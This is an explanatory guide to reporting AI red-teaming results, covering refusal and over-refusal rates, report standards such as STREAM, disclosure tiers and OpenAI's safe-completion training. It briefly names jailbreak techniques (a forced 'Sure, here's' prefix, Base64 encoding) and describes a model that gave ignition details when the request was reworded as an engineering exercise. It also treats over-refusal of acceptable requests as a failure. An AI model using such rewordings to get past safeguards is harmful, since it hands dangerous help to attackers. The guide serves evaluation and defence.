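# Documenting AI Red-Teaming Results: Refusal Rates, Vulnerability Logs, Benchmark Comparisons and Audits

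## What red-teaming results are and who relies on them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. In its most common form, a tester asks a chatbot for something it should refuse, such as help with a phishing website, varies the wording, and records which versions succeed. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, divides the work into four steps. First, the organisers assemble a team and set its objectives. The team then writes attack prompts and enters them. Next, it examines the outputs to see which attacks produced harmful content. Finally, the organisation acts on what it learned and may publish it. People who did not take part rely on the documents produced in the last two steps.

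"AI red teaming" is a broad term. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that people who had done red teaming in other fields often object that prompting a chatbot leaves out much of what those fields have learned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that some researchers worry the exercise can be more for show than for reducing risk.

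### The basic terms

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface or content filters. Testers always attack a system in one particular state, called the target system. It consists of the exact model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the settings, the tools the model can call and the safeguards around it. If any of these changes, earlier results apply to a different target system.

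A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets the system to comply anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two crude examples: adding a line that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and rewriting the request in Base64, a scheme that encodes text as letters and digits. An attacker who controls the settings can also change the system prompt instead of the request.

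A judge then decides whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person who reads the answer, a rule that searches it for stock refusal phrases, or a second model with grading instructions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, meant for use on many systems. Ofcom contrasts it with red teaming, where testers tailor their prompts to the system they are testing. Ofcom describes an early benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests. It had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and an automatic tool to score the answers. The distinction between benchmarks and red teaming has since become less clear, because a benchmark can consist of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on an earlier version that paired two tests, one with plain harmful prompts to set a reference level and one that tested systems under attack.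 It used both because two systems can score about the same on plain prompts and still differ a great deal in how easily someone can get around their safeguards.

A model report is the document a developer publishes about a model and its safety tests, usually titled "system card" or "model card". It is one of the main ways people outside the company learn about the developer's red-team results.

### Findings and rates

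Red teaming began in military war games, where one team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and then spread to cyber security, where red teams stage break-ins. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces this history through to language models. Early AI red teams mostly described things a system did that it should not do. Reusable sets of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench in 2023 and HarmBench in 2024, and automated judges then made it easy to run hundreds of attacks and report the results as a percentage. Such percentages are now routine. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counted as achieved.

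So red teaming now has two products, and they are easy to confuse because the same afternoon's work can yield both.

A finding is one documented failure. If a tester gets a request past a content filter by misspelling a word, an example from Ofcom, one transcript is enough to show that the gap exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The proof holds however many earlier attempts failed, though that number should have some effect on how worried people are.

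A rate is a share of cases, and people use it to estimate how often a system fails or holds up. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about patients who were never in the trial, and whether she is right depends on who was in it and what the researchers counted. Similarly, readers use a refusal rate measured on test requests to judge how a system will handle requests that nobody has sent yet.

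*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses the same distinction to choose testing tools for AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act. In an agent's outer layers, testers check whether a particular flaw is present. For the model at the centre, they measure how often, and under which kinds of attack, someone can get it to produce content it should refuse.

The record of a red-teaming finding has to let another person reproduce the failure, so it includes the exact input, the target system, the full answer and the date. It should also include the possible harm and who has to fix the problem, so that the finding reaches the right people. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it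 too. Cyber red teams have long-standing procedures for disclosing such findings, with duties for the testers and for the organisation that hosts them, but according to Sinha and colleagues, most AI red teams do not.

A team that saves only its successful attacks can report them as findings, but it can't compute a rate from them. To do that, it also needs to keep the failed attacks, which a bug hunter would discard, and record how it chose the requests, how many times it tried each one, and the judge's verdict on every answer.

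Even a complete log may not yield a meaningful failure rate. Ofcom notes that red teamers adjust their prompts as results come in and tend to focus on whatever looks weak. This helps them find failures, but the share of attacks that succeed then mostly reflects what they chose to test, so it is a poor measure of how often the system fails.

Readers misjudge red-teaming results when they treat a screenshot of one jailbreak as strong evidence that a system fails often, or a refusal rate close to 100% as strong evidence that a patient attacker will fail.

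### Who reads the results

The company developing an AI system reads its red-teaming results first, and uses them to decide what to repair and whether to release. Engineers need individual findings to make repairs, because a rate doesn't show them what to fix. Rates are needed to compare this month's version with last month's. Ofcom advises firms to keep open the option of stopping a launch if the vulnerabilities are excessive, which only works if the results arrive before the launch date and in a form that managers can act on. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that even within one company, developers tend to care about alignment and technical reproducibility, and policy teams about compliance and reputation.

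A customer is usually a business that builds someone else's model into its own product. Ofcom's example is a social media platform that plans to add an image and video chatbot that children are likely to use. The platform has to decide whether the model is fit for that purpose and what filters to add. It needs results on pornographic content from this chatbot, tested with the prompts that children and the people around them would type. An average over every kind of harm will not help it much.

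Regulators ask whether a firm has met its duties. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the services that Ofcom oversees must assess the risks of the generative AI functions they use and take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. A red-team report is obvious evidence for such an assessment. In 2024 Ofcom was still considering whether to recommend red teaming, partly because experts disagreed on how to do it and what it should lead to. There is still no finished standard for what a red-team report must contain.

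An independent auditor is a party outside the developer that checks the developer's claims against evidence. The auditor decides only whether the record supports the sentence in the model report, which is a narrower decision than the regulator's. Some outside bodies run their own attacks instead of checking the developer's record. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers safeguards against weapons development (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) and offensive hacking. FAR.AI used jailbreaks that are already widely accessible, and several frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, did not meet its minimal standard for resisting them.

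The last group of readers is the public, who can also see that leaderboard. People decide whether to use an assistant, whether to let their children use it, and what to demand from companies and legislators, but they have the least information to base these decisions on. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, point out that organisers invite the public to test existing systems but give them little say over systems still in development. The tests can also miss what people care about. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list misgendering, cultural erasure and coded hate speech as worries that users from marginalised groups have and that formal red teaming seldom covers. A high refusal rate on weapons and fraud does not address those worries.

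### An invented claim: "98% refusal"

Suppose a developer wants to show that its assistant refuses harmful requests. Its testers send the assistant 500 such requests, once each, and an automated judge marks 490 of the answers as refusals. The developer then prints "98% refusal" in its model report.

The arithmetic is right, and as a description of how this judge sorted these 500 answers the figure is exactly true. It is a rate, with no findings attached: the model report does not reproduce any of the requests or any of the ten answers that the judge did not mark as refusals. Most readers will want to use the figure for something larger, namely what the assistant will do when strangers with bad intentions start typing. For that they would need to know a good deal more:

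- Which target system did the testers attack, and is it the one that customers get?
- Where did the 500 requests come from, which harms do they cover, and would a full answer to each of them do any harm?
- Did the testers send plain requests or jailbreaks?
- What counts as a refusal? If the assistant objects and then supplies half the instructions, which pile does the answer go in?
- How often does the judge make mistakes, and in which direction?
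- What is in the other ten answers?
- What would the assistant have done on a second attempt, or a hundredth?
- How far might the figure move with a different 500 requests of the same kind?
- How many perfectly acceptable requests does the assistant also refuse?
- Has the developer repaired the ten failures, if they were failures, and tested again?
- Which other published percentages, if any, can a reader fairly set beside this one?
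- Has anyone outside the company seen the evidence?

Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges from the research literature on the same 520 answers from Meta's Llama-3, and the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rates in the literature they read are often ambiguous, and that the published code often leaves out the step that computes the rate. They add that these problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers logged their data in very fine detail. The existing logs were not enough for their own case study, so they had to run new experiments.

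## What a complete red-team report contains

A red team therefore has to know what to record before it starts, and official guidance is of limited help. NAAIMES is an international network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes red teaming and gives refusal testing as an example of what it does not cover. The closest reporting standard, STREAM, is for tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology.

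A red team can still borrow most of what it needs from documents like these. A complete report has eleven parts, each of which supports a conclusion that readers couldn't draw without it.

### Purpose, target system and testers

Testers start the report with the purpose of the exercise and the threat model, a description of the attackers and their aims, access, skill and resources. Readers need the threat model to tell which attackers the safeguards stop. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the biological agents that the US regulates most strictly. A red team should also state how many times the attackers will try and whether they know any jailbreaks.

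The statement of purpose also names the decision that depends on the results and the threshold at which a result would change it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they set such thresholds before or after the test. Without this disclosure, readers can't tell whether a 98% result met a threshold set in advance or someone chose the threshold to fit the result.

The next part identifies every component of the target system, especially which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards, so that testers learn how hard the safeguards are to bypass and what an attacker gets after bypassing them. Inferring one result from the other is risky. In two chemical and biological tests of an OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, possibly because the training that removed the second version's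 refusals also made it less capable.

If the developer doesn't list the safeguards, the reader can't tell what produced the refusals. The model may have declined all 490 requests by itself, or it may have declined 300 and an output filter caught the other 190. The difference matters to a business that plans to use the model with its own filter or with none.

The report then describes the testers' skills, access to the system, time and budget. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the level of detail they want with a sample passage about an internal team that spent six weeks and 240 person-hours on 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters and three methods of recovering knowledge that the developer had tried to remove from the model. Access matters as much as time, because a tester who controls the system prompt can try attacks that a tester with an ordinary account can't. Without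 this information, readers can't tell whether a low number of successful attacks reflects strong safeguards or weak attackers.

### Attacks, judge and results

Testers should record whether each request came from a public benchmark, the testers themselves, a model or real misuse. They should also note its language, whether it is a plain request or a jailbreak, and whether the attack took one message or a long conversation. If they used only part of a larger set, they should state the size of the full set and how they chose from it, as McCaslin and colleagues ask of capability tests. Without these details, readers can't tell which requests the result applies to or rule out that the developer trained the system to refuse these very requests.

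Red teams also change their attacks as they go. NAAIMES has a rule for capability tests that evaluators who adjust their procedure should document every round, including what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. For a red team, such a record shows whether an attack worked on the first try or after thirty revisions, which gives readers some idea of the effort a real attacker would need.

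The part on the judge starts with the instructions for sorting the answers. If the judge is a model, the testers give its version and the number of verdicts per answer. If people judge the answers, the testers give their qualifications, how many of them read each answer and how they settled disagreements. Testers should also report whether anyone compared an automated judge with human readers. In another sample passage in STREAM, three experts regrade a random tenth of the answers (192 of 1,920). Judges that count refusals can err more in one direction than the other, so a reader who knows nothing about the judge doesn't know what the developer means by "refusal".

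A report should give counts as well as percentages. It should state how many requests the testers used, how many attempts they made at each, how many verdicts there were of each kind, and how many cases they dropped because of a time-out or an unclear answer. It should also break the counts down by type of harm. Suppose 20 of the developer's 500 requests concern weapons, and five of the ten failures are among them. The assistant then failed on a quarter of the weapons requests and about 1% of the rest, but the overall figure is still 98%. A reader who sees only that percentage can't discover this difference or work out how far chance might have moved the figure, which depends on the number of requests.

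McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most capability tests. They include the maximum because a single dangerous answer can matter more than the average. In red teaming, the list of findings records such answers.

### Findings, repairs and limits

Most of the evidence for a finding belongs in the vulnerability log, the team's record of everything it found. The report can summarize every finding and its severity. Without that summary, if the judge marked all but ten answers as refusals, a reader can't tell whether those ten were all bland or one of them contained working instructions.

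Developers should then describe the repairs: what they changed, when, who retested it, and whether the retest used only the original attack or variations on it too. They should show the results from before and after the repair side by side. If the developer trains the assistant on its ten failures, runs the same 500 requests again and gets 500 refusals, the 100% refusal rate shows that the repair worked on those ten requests. It's a poor estimate of how the assistant handles new requests, because the developer has fitted the assistant to the test. Outside readers can't see this problem if the report gives only the second figure, and without a retest they don't know whether the failures are still there.

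Under limitations, testers list what they did not test, such as other languages, images, long conversations or repeated attempts. Without this list, readers tend to assume that "harmful requests" means all kinds of harmful requests.

The report should also disclose conflicts of interest by stating who paid for the tests, who chose the testers, who could stop publication, and whether anyone's bonus or contract depends on the outcome. Readers need this information to decide how much independent confirmation to ask for, even though a developer's own staff can do careful work and usually have better access than outsiders.

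The last part of the report compares the tested system with the released one. Developers often test a version that is still in training, and the system prompt and filters can change up to the day of release. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to label any tested version that is identical to the released one. If none is, developers get full credit only if they estimate how far the two differ in capability. A red team also has to estimate how far the safeguards differ, since a small filter adjustment can affect a refusal rate more than months of training. Without this comparison, the reported refusal rate may not apply to the released system.

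### STREAM, and how much of it applies to red teaming

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM because developers' reports on dangerous capabilities often omit basic details of their methods. They consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit, and a reviewer gives one point, half a point or nothing for each. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer can't get credit for a detail that appears only in someone else's benchmark paper.

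Nobody has to meet all 28 for one test, because some apply only to human graders, some only to automated ones, and some depend on whether the test has a human baseline. Human baselines are scores from people who took the same test as the model.

| Group in STREAM | What developers report | Use in a red-team report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Capability and threat model; scores that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent; a sample item with an answer | Applies, except that scores can rarely show the absence of a weakness |
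| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number and type of items; origin of the grading criteria; who or what graded, by what process, and with how much agreement | Applies, with the addition of attempts per request and the history of each attack |
| Model elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; methods of drawing out the model's full ability | Applies, but the attempts to bypass safeguards become the main subject |
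| Model performance (3) | Summary statistics; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Applies |
| Baseline performance (5) | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human baseline and what to compare with instead | Human baselines mostly drop out; another comparison takes their place |
| Results interpretation (5) | Conclusions and the evidence for them; what would prove them wrong; predictions; time for review before release; disagreements | Applies |

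The last column goes further than STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues say only that version 1 is not sufficient for red teaming and that many of its requirements will matter there too, though some may be unnecessary or need adapting.

Much of the adapting concerns refusals. Someone testing what a model knows about viruses treats a refusal as an obstacle, because an attacker who gets past it may still be able to reach the knowledge. Developers who follow STREAM therefore report jailbreaks as part of the test set-up, and the number of refused items as a possible distortion of the score. In a red-team report the refusals are the result, so a developer who copies in a STREAM section unchanged will have only a sentence or two on the main findings.

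Thresholds from capability tests don't transfer well to safeguard tests either. In one specimen passage, a developer treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. This is reasonable because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it will probably fail at the real work too. But a system that withstands easy attacks may still fail against harder ones, and testers can't be sure that they have tried the hardest.

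A useful baseline for a refusal rate is how the same model answers the same requests with its safeguards off. If it can't give a harmful answer even then, the refusals prevented very little. Comparing the rate with how often a human expert refuses would make little sense.

STREAM has no criteria for repairs, retests or over-refusal, and no general criterion for conflicts of interest, so a red team has to add all four to its report. STREAM does require developers to disclose the affiliations of human graders and their own role in any benchmark they wrote with an outside group.

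McCaslin and colleagues also supply a three-page template for developers to fill in. In their own trial answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They suggest that any outside evaluators a developer hires complete the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. The resulting score applies only to the report, so a developer can run a badly flawed test, describe it candidly and earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

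### The Canadian minimum and the US template

Twenty-eight criteria are a lot for a small evaluator. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes a much shorter list in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department. Evaluators should at minimum disclose:

- the intent of the measurement and the contexts of use it applies to;
- the methodology, meaning what they measure and how;
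- the model or system they tested, with its settings;
- caveats and limits on interpretation, including statistical uncertainty;
- potential conflicts of interest.

The list covers evaluations of every kind, and the post's explanations directly address several red-teaming problems. Evaluators should make clear whether a result reflects a single try or a user rewording the same request hundreds of times, as people do when attempting a jailbreak. If a model judged the results, they should disclose its version and prompt and report how far people checked its verdicts. ISED uses refusal counting as its example of where a model judge can skew a result. Almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from other, similar questions. For a score of 83 out of 100, the post gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival system that scores 87 may be no better.

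Of the eleven parts, the Canadian minimum omits the testers' skill and budget, the findings, the repairs and the comparison with the released system. A developer could meet all five of its points by accurately describing the 98% test, without saying what was in the ten other answers.

The post also points evaluators to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as an example of a practice it considers likely to spread. The centre is part of NIST, the American standards agency, and has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the centre's draft guidance on benchmarks, which also has a section on analysing and reporting results. ISED supports templates but wants them to remain flexible, since rigid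 ones can encourage developers to game the form. This is a real danger for red-team reports, because a developer can fill in a box for "refusal rate" even if the attacks used to measure it were weak.

### Who gets to see which parts

Some of the eleven parts are dangerous to publish because attackers could use them, such as a jailbreak that still works or a full answer to a request for weapon instructions. Evaluators therefore divide the report into layers. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public; trusted bodies such as governments and independent oversight organisations; and the developer, who needs the details to fix the flaws. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian position as favouring maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure".

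The most specific scheme of this kind is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It reflects preliminary thinking across the Forum's member firms. The scheme applies to biology tests, which the Forum considers to include red-teaming exercises.

Tier 1 is for everyone and contains the research question, general method, participant profile, models tested, sample tasks, how the evaluators analysed the data, main findings and limitations. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers, who also receive the full threat model, detailed methods, a detailed interpretation of the results and an outline of how the evaluators enhanced the model. Tier 3 is private and contains specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. A vulnerability is shared only with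 those who need it to make a decision, such as the developer, the company deploying the model or a national security agency. They may share it more widely once it is fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months.

STREAM and the Forum's tiers differ on two points. McCaslin and colleagues want a public threat model that names the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capabilities of concern, while the Forum keeps fully specified threat models in Tier 2. STREAM also gives full credit only for a detailed public account of how testers drew out the model's abilities. The Forum acknowledges that many experts support this, but it found too little consensus to put such details in Tier 1. It suggests publishing the number of hours spent on this work, or general principles, instead. This is a workable compromise for a red-team report, because readers can learn a good deal about the strength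 of the test from the hours and the type of attack, while attackers learn little.

The right tier can also depend on the result, which is a harder problem. If a test shows that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum understandably advises against naming the model in public. But if evaluators name the models that did well and say nothing about some that did badly, the public record will make the systems look better than they are, and the absence of a published failure will be weak evidence that nobody found one.

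The private tier also has a drawback for other developers, who may have the same weakness, as Google did in the case from Sinha and colleagues. The Forum's scheme puts other developers in Tier 2, so they might learn that a model is vulnerable, but not which model or attack method, until the first developer has finished its repair.

### What withholding costs the reader

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold attack details and test items. ISED compares publishing jailbreak results in full to handing the public a step-by-step playbook. Publishing even harmless test items is a problem, because anything on the internet can end up in the next model's training data. A model that has seen the 500 requests may refuse them from memory and still answer a new one. Withholding a few items helps only a little, since developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. ISED therefore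 concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially. A much better score on the published items than on the hidden ones then suggests that the model has seen the published items.

If a report leaves out the requests, readers can't check whether they were really harmful or whether a refusal was the right response. Readers also can't repeat the test or judge how inventive the testers were without seeing the attacks. They have to trust the developer, and McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that abused such trust: Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

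Their remedy is an attestation. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement. This helps if the statement is specific. "We read all 500 requests and judged 480 of them to be clearly harmful" is useful to readers, while "We reviewed the evaluation" is nearly worthless. Even with a good attestation, the public has to rely on someone else's reading, and the institute needs the time and expertise to do that reading.

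The Forum reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders then need to examine the claim and the details are less dangerous. A claim of 98% refusal is also reassuring, but the argument applies to it only partly. The 490 refusals contain little sensitive information, but the other ten answers may be dangerous, so a developer could publish the refusals and keep those ten answers private.

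Safety can justify keeping attack details out of a public report, but it is a poor reason to omit the number of requests, the number of attempts, the model version, the testers' hours or whether anyone checked the judge. An attacker gains almost nothing from this information.

### A skeleton report for the "98% refusal" claim

The skeleton below fills in the eleven parts for the invented assistant and adds more invented details. Several entries record things the developer did not do, and these belong in the report. Under a similar rule in STREAM, a developer that never compared its automated grader with human experts can still earn full credit if it discloses this and briefly explains why.

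| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | An automated judge marked 490 of 500 answers as refusals (98%), with one attempt per request. |
| **Purpose and threat model** | To help decide on release. The attacker is a member of the public with an ordinary account and no technical skill, who asks once. Threshold, set before the test: 475 refusals. |
| **Target system** | Version 2.1, build of 3 March. Customer system prompt, default settings, no tools. Refusal training and output filter on. No test with the filter off. |
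| **Testers** | Four employees, none with expertise in weapons or cyber crime. Ordinary user access. Two weeks. |
| **Attacks and prompts** | 500 plain requests in English, which the testers wrote for this test. Six types of harm. No jailbreaks. No changes after the first run. |
| **Judge** | A language model (version and instructions in the annex), one verdict per answer. No comparison with human readers. |
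| **Results** | 490 refusals, 10 other answers, no exclusions. Counts for each type of harm in the annex. Over-refusal not measured. |
| **Findings** | Ten answers in the vulnerability log as possible findings. Severity not yet assigned. |
| **Fixes and retests** | None so far. |
| **Limitations** | The result does not cover jailbreaks, repeated attempts, long conversations, images or languages other than English. |
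| **Conflicts of interest** | The developer's own staff wrote the requests, chose the judge and wrote the report. The developer paid for the work. |
| **Tested and released system** | Same model version, system prompt and filter. The released assistant can also search the web, which the tested one could not. |
| **Disclosure** | Public: this page, the annex and two sample requests. Developer only: the other 498 requests and the ten answers. No outside party has seen them, so there is no attestation. |

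## How refusal rates are defined

The hypothetical developer counted 490 refusals, a rate of 98%, and did not measure over-refusal. The rate depends on which requests the developer decided the assistant should refuse and which answers it counted as refusals.

### Refusal and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that it refuses. Testers need a separate set of requests for each rate. If a developer sends an assistant 200 acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to recognise a phishing website, and the assistant refuses 30 of them, its over-refusal rate is 15%.

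| | Assistant refused | Assistant did not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It should refuse** | A = 490 | B = 10 | 500 |
| **It should not refuse** | C = 30 | D = 170 | 200 |

Refusal rate = A ÷ (A + B) = 490 ÷ 500 = 98%

Over-refusal rate = C ÷ (C + D) = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

The refusal rate uses only the top row, so a program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message scores 100%, although it is useless. The problem appears only in its over-refusal rate, which is also 100%. A system that refuses half of all requests at random scores 50% on both rates.

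The gap between the two rates roughly measures how well a system tells harmful requests from acceptable ones. It is 83 points for the invented assistant and zero for the program that refuses everything. But the gap can't replace the two rates, because assistants with the same gap can perform differently. An assistant with 84% refusal and 1% over-refusal also has a gap of 83 points, but it fails to refuse 80 of the 500 harmful requests, compared with 10 for the invented assistant. Chinese standards set numeric thresholds for both rates.

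The measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on which acceptable requests the testers choose. Two hundred requests for cake recipes would probably give a rate of 0%, so testers look for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Someone also has to decide which row each request belongs in. Suppose an outside reader reviews the 500 "harmful" requests and judges 20 of them acceptable, all of which the assistant had refused. Moving those 20 to the bottom row hardly changes the refusal rate (470 of 480, or 97.9%), but it raises over-refusal from 15% to almost 23% (50 of 220). A developer that reports only the refusal rate has little reason to notice that its labels were too strict.

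### What counts as a refusal

Many answers are neither a clear refusal nor full compliance, and sometimes there is no answer at all.

| Outcome | What the user gets | Is it a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright decline | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | Yes |
| Decline with a safe alternative | A decline, then harmless help with a related, legitimate aim | Usually yes |
| Safe partial answer | General information without the dangerous details, and no explicit decline | Only if all harmless output counts |
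| Harmful partial answer | An objection or a warning, then some of the instructions | No, though a judge that searches for stock phrases may count it |
| Filter block | A notice from a filter in place of the model's answer | Yes for the whole system, no for the model alone |
| Empty output | Nothing | Unclear until someone checks the logs |
| Technical error | A time-out or an error message | No, because the system decided nothing |

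Safe partial answers cause the most disagreement. An assistant asked for a phishing website might explain in general terms how phishing works and how companies teach their staff to spot it. This answer never declines the request, but it gives a criminal almost no help. Readers who want to know how often the assistant hands out harmful material will want to count it as a success, unlike those who want to know whether the assistant follows an instruction to decline such requests.

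Suppose someone now reads the invented assistant's 490 "refusals" and finds 460 outright declines (including notices from the output filter), 20 safe partial answers and 10 technical errors. The refusal rate then depends on the definition:

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outright declines only | 460 ÷ 500 | 92% |
| Outright declines and safe partial answers | 480 ÷ 500 | 96% |
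| All harmless output, errors included | 490 ÷ 500 | 98% |
| Outright declines and safe partial answers, with errors removed from the total | 480 ÷ 490 | 98% |

Two people can agree on what every answer says and still report refusal rates of 92% and 98%, because they define refusal differently. The difference is larger than it looks, because the assistant did not refuse 40 requests under the strictest definition and 10 under the loosest.

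Errors are the hardest results to defend as refusals, because no answer came back. If the server had been down for the whole test, all 500 requests would have failed, and the developer could have reported "100% refusal". A real user who gets a time-out will send the message again, so the testers should do the same. The share of harmless answers would then be between 96%, if all ten repeated requests end in harmful answers, and 98%, if they all end in declines or safe partial answers. The developer's report lists "no exclusions", which here means that the developer counted the ten errors as refusals.

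The developer can avoid most of this trouble by reporting the count in each category: 460 outright declines, 20 safe partial answers, 10 technical errors and 10 other answers. Readers can then apply whichever definition suits their purpose.

### When the attack success rate is one minus the refusal rate

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives the attack success rate if both rates cover the same requests, the testers made one attempt at each, and every answer is either a refusal or a success for the attacker. The last condition often fails, so a 98% refusal rate may not mean a 2% attack success rate.

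Suppose an expert finds usable instructions in four of the ten other answers, and the remaining six are muddled or wrong. The attack success rate is then 4 out of 500, or 0.8%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% overstates this, giving 2% with the 98% refusal rate and 8% with the stricter 92% rate.

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% can also underestimate the attack success rate. The judge may count an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if the requested instructions follow two paragraphs later. Repeated attempts have a similar effect, since a single-attempt refusal rate doesn't account for an attacker who fails on the first try but may succeed on the tenth.

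### Safe completions

All of these definitions rest on the assumption that a system should refuse a harmful request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI question it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They propose training and grading models on whether the output is safe, whatever form it takes.

Yuan and colleagues open with two requests for the same electrical details, which someone would need to ignite a firework compound from a distance. One is worded like an engineering exercise, and the other begins "Tell me how to light" the compound. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the first in full technical detail and refused the second in one sentence. A tester would have recorded a 0% refusal rate with a test set made only of the engineering wording, and 100% with only the blunt wording. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which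 teaches a model to judge what the user intends, so a user who hides a bad intent, or has none, can get a full answer.

Their alternative has two training stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which another model consulted the safety policy before answering. It learns to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, a "safe-completion" that gives a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests something else.

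In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

As a made-up example, a complete set of dangerous instructions might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it scores 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 scores 0.1. A refusal that also points a fireworks operator to the manufacturer's data sheet and the safety standards might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, so it scores 0.6. The model can therefore score higher than a bare refusal would without giving away anything dangerous.

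OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, it should consider whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

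Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released models that also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each. An automated grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. Each prompt also had an automated intent label of benign, malicious or "dual-use", meaning that its purpose was unclear.

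In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A refusal rate can't show this difference, because a vague hint and a working protocol each count as one failure.

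There are reasons to discount some of these results. A flat refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score by definition, so part of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the scale. The automated safety grader applied OpenAI's own policy. In the controlled pair, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe. The prompts were fixed in advance, so nobody reworded a request after seeing the answer, as a red teamer would.

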